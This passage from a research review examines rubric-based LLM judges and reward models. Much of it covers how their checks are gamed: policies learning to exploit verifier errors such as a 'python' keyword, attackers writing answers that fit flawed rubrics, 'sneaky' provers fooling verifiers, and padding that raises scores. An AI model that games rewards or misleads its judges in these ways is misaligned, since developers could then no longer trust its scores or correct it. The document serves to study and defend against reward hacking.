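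In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a method in which the judge answers the question first, then uses its own answer as the reference for grading another model's. Across 11 judges, this raised the correlation between answering a question correctly and grading it correctly by about 0.35 on average, after controlling for whether the graded answer was correct. On MMLU Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that answered more than half the questions correctly. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this is because a judge with a wrong answer may penalise a correct one for not matching it.

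Judges may form their own answer and use it as a reference without being told to. On the same kind of short questions as before, Kumar and colleagues' judge wrongly flagged 20% of correct answers when it saw the answer alone and 54% when it also saw the question. Seeing the question seems to have led the judge to do this, but that explanation is tentative because the two prompts also differed in wording.

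Kawabata and Sugawara have a good reply to the objection. They train C2's verifier on labels based on the preferences in UltraFeedback, a dataset built from AI feedback, and not on the verifier's own judgement. If the verifier would judge a pair wrongly without a rubric, the helpful rubric for that pair contradicts the verifier's judgement, and training penalises the verifier for rejecting that rubric.

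But a verifier can still earn a lot of reward by taking a shortcut and checking only whether a rubric agrees with its own opinion. Every training pair with rubrics has one rubric favouring the right answer and one favouring the wrong answer. The verifier will label both correctly if its opinion is right and both incorrectly if it is wrong. Its accuracy on rubrics therefore equals its accuracy on pairs, so if it judges 75% of the pairs correctly, it also labels 75% of the rubrics correctly, and training has to teach it a better method from the remaining 25%.

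The test with mixed rubrics gives some evidence that C2 learned more than this. If Qwen3 had always given the verdict it would have reached without a rubric, its accuracy would have stayed the same as the share of bad rubrics changed. Its accuracy fell from 76% to 70%, so the rubrics did influence some verdicts. However, they may have shaped the verifier's opinion as it read them, rather than changed an opinion it already held.

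A direct test would be to take the cases that C2's verifier gets wrong without a rubric, give the verifier a helpful rubric for each, and count how often it accepts the rubric and changes its verdict. A verifier that checks only whether the rubric agrees with its own verdict would score zero. Kawabata and Sugawara don't report this figure.

### How rejecting a doubtful rubric can give the worse verdict

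A check can also go wrong when the judge's opinion of the rubric is reasonable. Suppose a judge is 80% sure that answer A is better than answer B, and then receives a rubric that points to B. The judge knows that 70% of the rubrics from this source are sound and point to the better answer, while the other 30% are so poor that they point to either answer at random.

A would be better in 80 of 100 such cases. For those 80 cases, 56 rubrics would be sound and 24 random, and half of the random ones would point to A. The rest of the table comes from the same calculation for the other 20 cases.

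| | Rubric points to A | Rubric points to B |
|---|---|---|
| A is better | 68 | 12 |
| B is better | 3 | 17 |

The rubric points to B in 29 cases and is sound in 14 of them, so the judge's trust in the rubric should fall from 70% to 48%. If the judge rejects any rubric that is more likely to be poor than sound, it will reject this one and return to A. Yet B is better in 17 of the 29 cases, or 59%, so A is the less likely answer. The rubric's conclusion is probably right even though the rubric is probably poor, because a random rubric still sometimes points to the better answer.

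Over all 100 cases, a judge that always returned to A would be right 80 times, the same as with no rubric. A judge that always followed the rubric would be right 85 times.

With the same source, this problem arises only when the judge starts out between about 79% and 85% sure of A. Trust in the rubric doesn't fall below half until the judge is more than about 79% sure, and above 85% A remains the better choice anyway. The problem also depends on which answer poor rubrics favor. If they always favored the worse answer, the chance that the rubric is sound and the chance that B is better would both be 37%, so rejecting the rubric would be right.

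C2's prompt calls a rubric misleading if it is flawed or off the point, or if following it would lead to the wrong answer. The two definitions give different results in this example, because the chance that the rubric meets the first is 52% and the chance that it meets the second is only 41%. Kawabata and Sugawara's training labels are based on the rubric's effect on the verdict, so a verifier that had learned them well would accept this rubric, while a reviewer that looks only for faults would reject it.

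### Flagging a conflict, or giving the material less weight

A judge can grade by the reference and separately note that the reference looks wrong. Lee and colleagues' standard prompt allowed only three replies, for correct, incorrect and not attempted, so a judge that believed the reference was false could object only by giving the wrong grade. Adding a separate place for objections might improve adherence to the reference, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

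Suppose an exam has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 50 of them. A judge answers 90% correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to those in the key. If it overrides the key whenever they disagree, it will correct about 45 entries and spoil about 95, making the key worse. If it only flags the disagreements, a person can review about 140 entries instead of 1,000, correct the 45 and leave the 95 alone. In practice, both the judge and the key are more likely to be wrong on hard questions, so the judge would probably catch fewer of the key's errors.

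Flagging works well for material that many verdicts share, such as an answer key or a company policy. C2 writes a new rubric for every pair of answers, and no one would review thousands of those by hand. But its verifier already gives the label separately from the verdict, so a developer could exclude the cases it labels misleading from the training data, or have a person review a sample of them.

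Where nobody can review the conflict, the judge can give doubtful material less weight instead of rejecting it. The usual method is to add log-odds. If *r* is the observation that the rubric points to B, then

log odds of B, given *r* = log odds of B before + log [*p*(*r* | B is better) / *p*(*r* | A is better)]

In the example, the judge's own opinion contributes log(0.20/0.80) = −1.386, and the rubric contributes log(0.85/0.15) = 1.735. The sum is about 0.35, which corresponds to the 59% chance that B is better. A source that is right only half the time contributes log(1) = 0, so the judge doesn't need a separate step to reject it. Furuhashi and colleagues tested a rough version of this idea by giving a judge a checklist only if its repeated verdicts disagreed, so the checklist counted only when the judge's own opinion was weak.

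The calculation requires accurate estimates of the judge's confidence and of how often the source is right. A developer could get both from a few hundred labelled cases, but would need separate estimates for each kind of request, because a rubric generator may be reliable on chat and unreliable on safety. The formula also assumes that the rubric and the judge err independently. C2's generator and verifier start as copies of the same model and probably share many mistakes, so when they agree, the rubric should raise the verifier's confidence by less than the formula implies.

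## How validity checks can be gamed

If a generator or policy earns more reward when a check errs, training will tend to push it toward outputs that cause those errors. The check's average accuracy is then a poor guide to how well it will work. The estimates so far assume that errors are accidental, so they don't account for this.

### Biased criteria that look sound

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, found that a rubric can read naturally, pass validation on a benchmark and still consistently skew a judge's verdicts on other kinds of request. Someone who only reads the criteria may well miss this. Developers can check for it by comparing verdicts with and without the rubric on labelled cases of the kind they need to judge. The sample has to be fairly large. Accuracy measured on 100 cases has a standard error of about four points, so a skew that lowers accuracy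 by five points could easily go unnoticed.

### Trying until something passes

Suppose a check accepts one bad rubric in ten. If someone writes 20 bad rubrics and uses whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The check's error rate on each bad rubric is still 10%, but that rate no longer describes the rubrics that reach the verifier, because they were chosen for passing. Repeating the check and taking a majority vote doesn't stop a bad rubric that passes every time.

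Trying again after a rejection can still be reasonable when nobody wants a bad rubric to pass. C2 judges without a rubric after a rejection, but a developer could instead have the generator keep writing rubrics until one passes. The table uses the earlier accuracies for Qwen3 and the illustrative check, which rejects 80% of misleading rubrics and 20% of helpful ones.

| Share of the generator's rubrics that mislead | One rubric, then judge unaided | Redraw until one passes |
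|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
| 95% | 59.3% | 53.7% |

Redrawing rubrics until one passes the validity check helps on requests that the generator handles fairly well. On requests that it handles badly, 83% of the rubrics that eventually pass are still misleading, and the verifier never falls back on judging without a rubric, which would give 61.0% accuracy.

Reinforcement learning carries out a similar search without anyone intending it, because it makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that whether a policy can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment they describe, a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers that contained the word "python". The policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the trigger for wrongly accepting an answer was that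 it opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't learn to use it.

A validity check would face the same pressure if developers rewarded a generator for getting its rubrics accepted. EvoRubric partly rewards its generator this way, and the share of invalid criteria rose gradually during training. Kawabata and Sugawara train C2's generator on how rubrics affect the untrained base model's verdict, not on whether the trained verifier accepts them.

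This training can also lead to gaming less directly, because it teaches the generator to write rubrics that strongly sway the base model. During training, the gold label ensures that these rubrics favour the better answer. In use, the generator must rely on its own prediction of which answer is better. When that prediction is wrong, it may write a persuasive rubric for the worse answer. The verifier started as a copy of the same base model, so the rubric may sway it too.

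The test with mixed rubrics can't settle this, because its bad rubrics were just poor samples from the untrained model, and nobody had optimised them to get past the verifier. A better test would compare how often the verifier accepts misleading rubrics from the trained generator and from the untrained one.

### Answers written to fit the rubric

A rubric can also work well on ordinary answers and fail once someone writes answers to fit it. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this with 169 questions that demand a conclusion the supplied evidence can't support. An honest answer has to say what is missing or in conflict. Each question comes with a certificate, which lists what an honest answer must include and which claims it must not make. The test has four steps:

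1. A generator sees the question and the evidence, but not the certificate, and writes a rubric that scores answers from 0 to 100.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer that aims for the highest score, whether or not the answer is honest.
3. A judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest answer prepared in advance.
4. A final verifier, also Claude Opus 5, compares the attacker's answer with the certificate.

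The attack succeeds if the attacker's answer breaks the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

One question required a single, unhedged percentage for the probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The evidence included no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain results for hospital patients. Claude Sonnet's rubric awarded 20 points for answering 0.0% on prevention on the grounds that no trial existed, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. It awarded another 30 points for stating one number and avoiding uncertain language. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100. The honest answer, which explained that the evidence gives no such probability, scored 36.

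Across 150 of the questions, the attacker succeeded against 8% of the rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the best of eleven generators, and 26% of those from GPT-5.4-mini, the worst. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of question. For three Claude generators, the attacker's success rate was 52% to 60% when the evidence was insufficient and zero when the question rested on a false premise.

Qin and colleagues also selected 45 hard questions on which earlier rubrics had failed. Failure rates on these questions ranged from 36% to 98%. A generic rubric that rewarded decisive answers failed 64% of the time, and seven of the eleven generators did worse. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from specific criteria exactly which false claim to make.

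When the certificates themselves were turned into rubrics, the attacker failed on all 45 questions. Rubrics that withstand the attacker therefore exist, but this result is not very surprising, because the rubric and the final verifier relied on the same certificate. A developer with a certificate for every question would also have little need for a generator.

Telling the generator to reward faithful use of the evidence and penalise overclaiming helped somewhat.

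| Generator | Attacks that succeeded, plain prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 22% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 42% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67% | 49% |

With only 45 questions, the first two drops could be chance, and the third is only modest evidence of a real effect.

The same kind of rubric did much better without an attacker. Claude Sonnet wrote five answers to each of 18 of the hard questions without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the highest scorer. For five questions, none of the answers was honest, so no rubric could have helped. For the other 13, the judge picked an honest answer every time. The sample is small, and the true failure rate could be as high as about 20%, but the result fits the idea that the rubrics fail mainly under attack.

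The judge applied every rubric literally, so none of these rates includes a validity check. A check like C2's might well catch the ivermectin rubric, whose mistake is visible from the evidence. An attacker who knew about the check could write an answer that also defends the rubric's reasoning. Qin and colleagues did not test either possibility.

### Faults of the verifier and faults of the rubric

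A policy in training doesn't read the rubric as an attacker might, but it can learn from the scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics. They distinguished two ways its reward could rise without real improvement. The verifier may credit a criterion the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be worse.

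To find the verifier's mistakes, the study had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 mark the same answers with the same rubrics. At regular points in training, it took the criteria that the verifier had just started to credit and measured the share, by weight, that all three judges rejected.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of the policy's newly earned credit that was for content missing from its answers rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

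The weaker verifier made about seven times as many mistakes in applying criteria, but both made the same kinds in similar proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or only mentioned the right topic, and they inferred claims that the answers never stated. A validity check doesn't prevent these mistakes.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no other judge. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and compare how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

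Δ = average of [log *p*(answer | request) − log *p*(answer | request, rubric)]

Δ is a per-token average. It is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. With the weak verifier, Δ and the three judges' scores stopped improving at about the same time, midway through training, while the verifier's own score kept rising. A developer could use Δ to decide when to stop training. But the judges also used the rubric, so their agreement with Δ doesn't show that Δ would expose a bad rubric.

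The second kind of fault persisted with the better verifier. Using the medical rubrics, the three judges preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of requests, but without a rubric they preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

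In the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight was for the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for correctness or things an answer should avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that this imbalance led the policy to add material, though they acknowledge their evidence is correlational.

A rubric that leads to overlong answers when used in training would be hard for a validity check to catch. Each criterion may be reasonable, and the rubric may pick the better of two ordinary answers. The fault shows only after training has made the answers long. By then all the answers in a group may be too long, so a verifier that compares them with one another has no concise answer to compare them with.

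### Checking the final checker

All these findings depend on a judge that the researchers trust more than the one under test. To see how much the choice of trusted judge matters, Qin and colleagues replaced only the final verifier and kept the same 45 rubrics from Claude Opus 5, the same attacks by GPT-5.5 and the same scores from the judge under test.

| Final verifier | Attacks counted as successful |
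|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.3% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 75.6% |

The other two verifiers also flagged every attack that Opus flagged, so the dispute is over the additional ones. GPT-5.6-sol also rejected three of the 45 supposedly honest answers. Those answers omitted things that the certificates required or, in one case, credited a figure to the wrong source, so its strictness was at least partly justified. In an earlier comparison, one of the researchers agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 answers, but those were different answers. The true rate remains unknown, but the headline figures of 8% to 26% may be too low because they came from Opus, the most lenient of the three.

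Judges can disagree even more about whether training helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares an untrained model with policies trained on rubrics, using two judges that were not given a rubric. On medical questions, both judges preferred the untrained model. On science questions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90.3%, so a developer using only one of them would have confidently concluded either that training helped or that it hurt.

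Developers can avoid an endless chain of checkers by using a judge that plays no part in training. This judge can be imperfect and still useful, because the policy has had no chance to learn its mistakes. That advantage shrinks if developers keep using the judge's scores to choose among many training runs, since the selection can favour runs that exploit those mistakes. People eventually have to examine a sample of the verdicts themselves. With 200 randomly chosen verdicts, they could estimate the judge's error rate to within about seven percentage points, provided that they can recognise the errors.

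### Attacking a rubric before using it

Developers can also look for a verifier's weaknesses before the policy exploits them. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to do this on school mathematics problems. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that convinced a verifier, and a "sneaky" prover earned it for wrong solutions that did the same. The verifier trained on solutions from both. Over several rounds it became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the training also made that prover better at misleading people. The method needs known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and open-ended tasks don't have them.

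*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics without known answers. In its system, RubricArmor, an attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and states what is wrong with the answer. In one example, the rubric checks only whether the answer names the capital of France, and an answer correctly gives Paris but places it in Asia. The attack counts if a verifier awards full marks and a separate judge that doesn't see the rubric confirms that the fault is real and serious. Another model then repairs the rubric. The system keeps the repair only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, stopping early if three in a row bring no change.

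Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. The table shows how often the better answer scored higher, with half credit for ties.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rubric written directly from the request | 70.1% |
| Attacker describes possible faults but writes no answer | 71.7% |
| System writes answers, but not deliberately flawed ones | 72.8% |
| Best rival method | 74.0% |
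| Full RubricArmor | 77.1% |

In the comparison with the two weakened versions, asking a model to criticise its own rubric brought little improvement. Most of the gain came only when the model had to produce a flawed answer that really passed the rubric. The rubrics barely grew, from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark, so the system mainly improved existing criteria.

Policies trained with these rubrics had the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a rival method won slightly more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, but RubricArmor had the higher length-adjusted win rate (33.6% to 31.9%), which suggests that its rubrics rewarded padding less. However, Yang and colleagues didn't track whether the training score diverged from real quality, so their evidence on reward hacking is indirect.

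One model plays the attacker, the judge of faults, the repairer and the reviewer. If it hasn't learned that a drug dose is dangerous, it can neither plant that error nor recognise it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a mistaken judge can damage a rubric. The attacks stop succeeding when this model can't find any more that work, but a policy that produces thousands of answers in training may still find a gap.

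### Making criteria count together

When a reward adds up scores on separate criteria, a policy can make up for missing an important one by meeting several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes ProRubric, which gathers the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. An answer earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also specifies a failure, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit.

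Suppose three equally weighted criteria form one group, and the policy meets them independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the reward adds them up, raising any of these probabilities by 0.1 increases the expected reward by about 0.033. If all three must hold, the same change adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 for an easy criterion and 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 for the hard one, so the policy gains most from improving on the hard one.

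In the medical experiments, a small model, Qwen3-4B, was trained on different versions of the reward. Coverage is its score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on doctor-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Criteria added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
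| Criteria added up, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the policy trained on the sum wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria, while the ProRubric policy wrote about half as much and met both.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding them up must be part of the problem. But ProRubric recovers less than 40% of the loss, and asking for one overall score recovers just as much. The rest could be due to the rubrics' lack of penalties, which is Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. ProRubric also still adds up the groups, so extra material still raises the score.

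Grouping also makes a validity check more important. When criteria are summed, a bad one can lose an answer only that criterion's weight, but in a group it can cancel the credit for all the sound criteria beside it. If a group for the swimming-pool summary required two sentences and also at least eight, no answer could earn anything from that group.

The same work includes a small test that developers could run before any training. It edits 300 answers in ways that should not raise the score and records how the reward changes. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Such a reward encourages padding, even if every criterion passes review.

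### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) leaves the rubric unchanged but ignores a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. All answers to a request are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to stop the policy from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion every time, such as opening each answer with a tidy list.

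Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both leads average 2 points. The variance of the first lead is 0.25 × 4² = 4, and the variance of the second is 0.25 × (1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 1. Dropout therefore makes the signal noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, so a model should be slower to learn tricks that rely on one criterion.

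GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much to run, scored the policy on separate benchmarks. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave Qwen3-8B.

| Criteria dropped | Medical: peak | Medical: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

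Without dropout, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same benchmark kept climbing. Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On science questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. Each result comes from a single training run.

Stopping at the peak would have worked better than either form of dropout. A developer needs a trustworthy judge to find the peak, but running one every 20 steps takes far less compute than using it for every reward. Dropout is most useful as extra protection when the stopping point is uncertain.

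Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If two criteria check the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Dropout can't replace a validity check. On average, it doesn't change the direction of training, so a criterion that rewards length still pushes the policy toward long answers. It also can't add a penalty that the rubric lacks.

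### Judges from different model families

A policy can learn which flaws one family of models tends to overlook, and a judge from another family may notice them. In the ProRubric experiments, before training, a judge from the same family as the training verifier accepted answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected on about a quarter of the doctors' criteria. After training on summed criteria, that share rose to nearly half. A developer who evaluated the policy with a judge from the training verifier's family would have underestimated the damage.

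Replacing the reward judge with a panel of models from several families would probably reduce such errors, but models from different companies share many mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did. A varied panel also doesn't correct the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used judges from three companies, and the rubric still reversed their preference.
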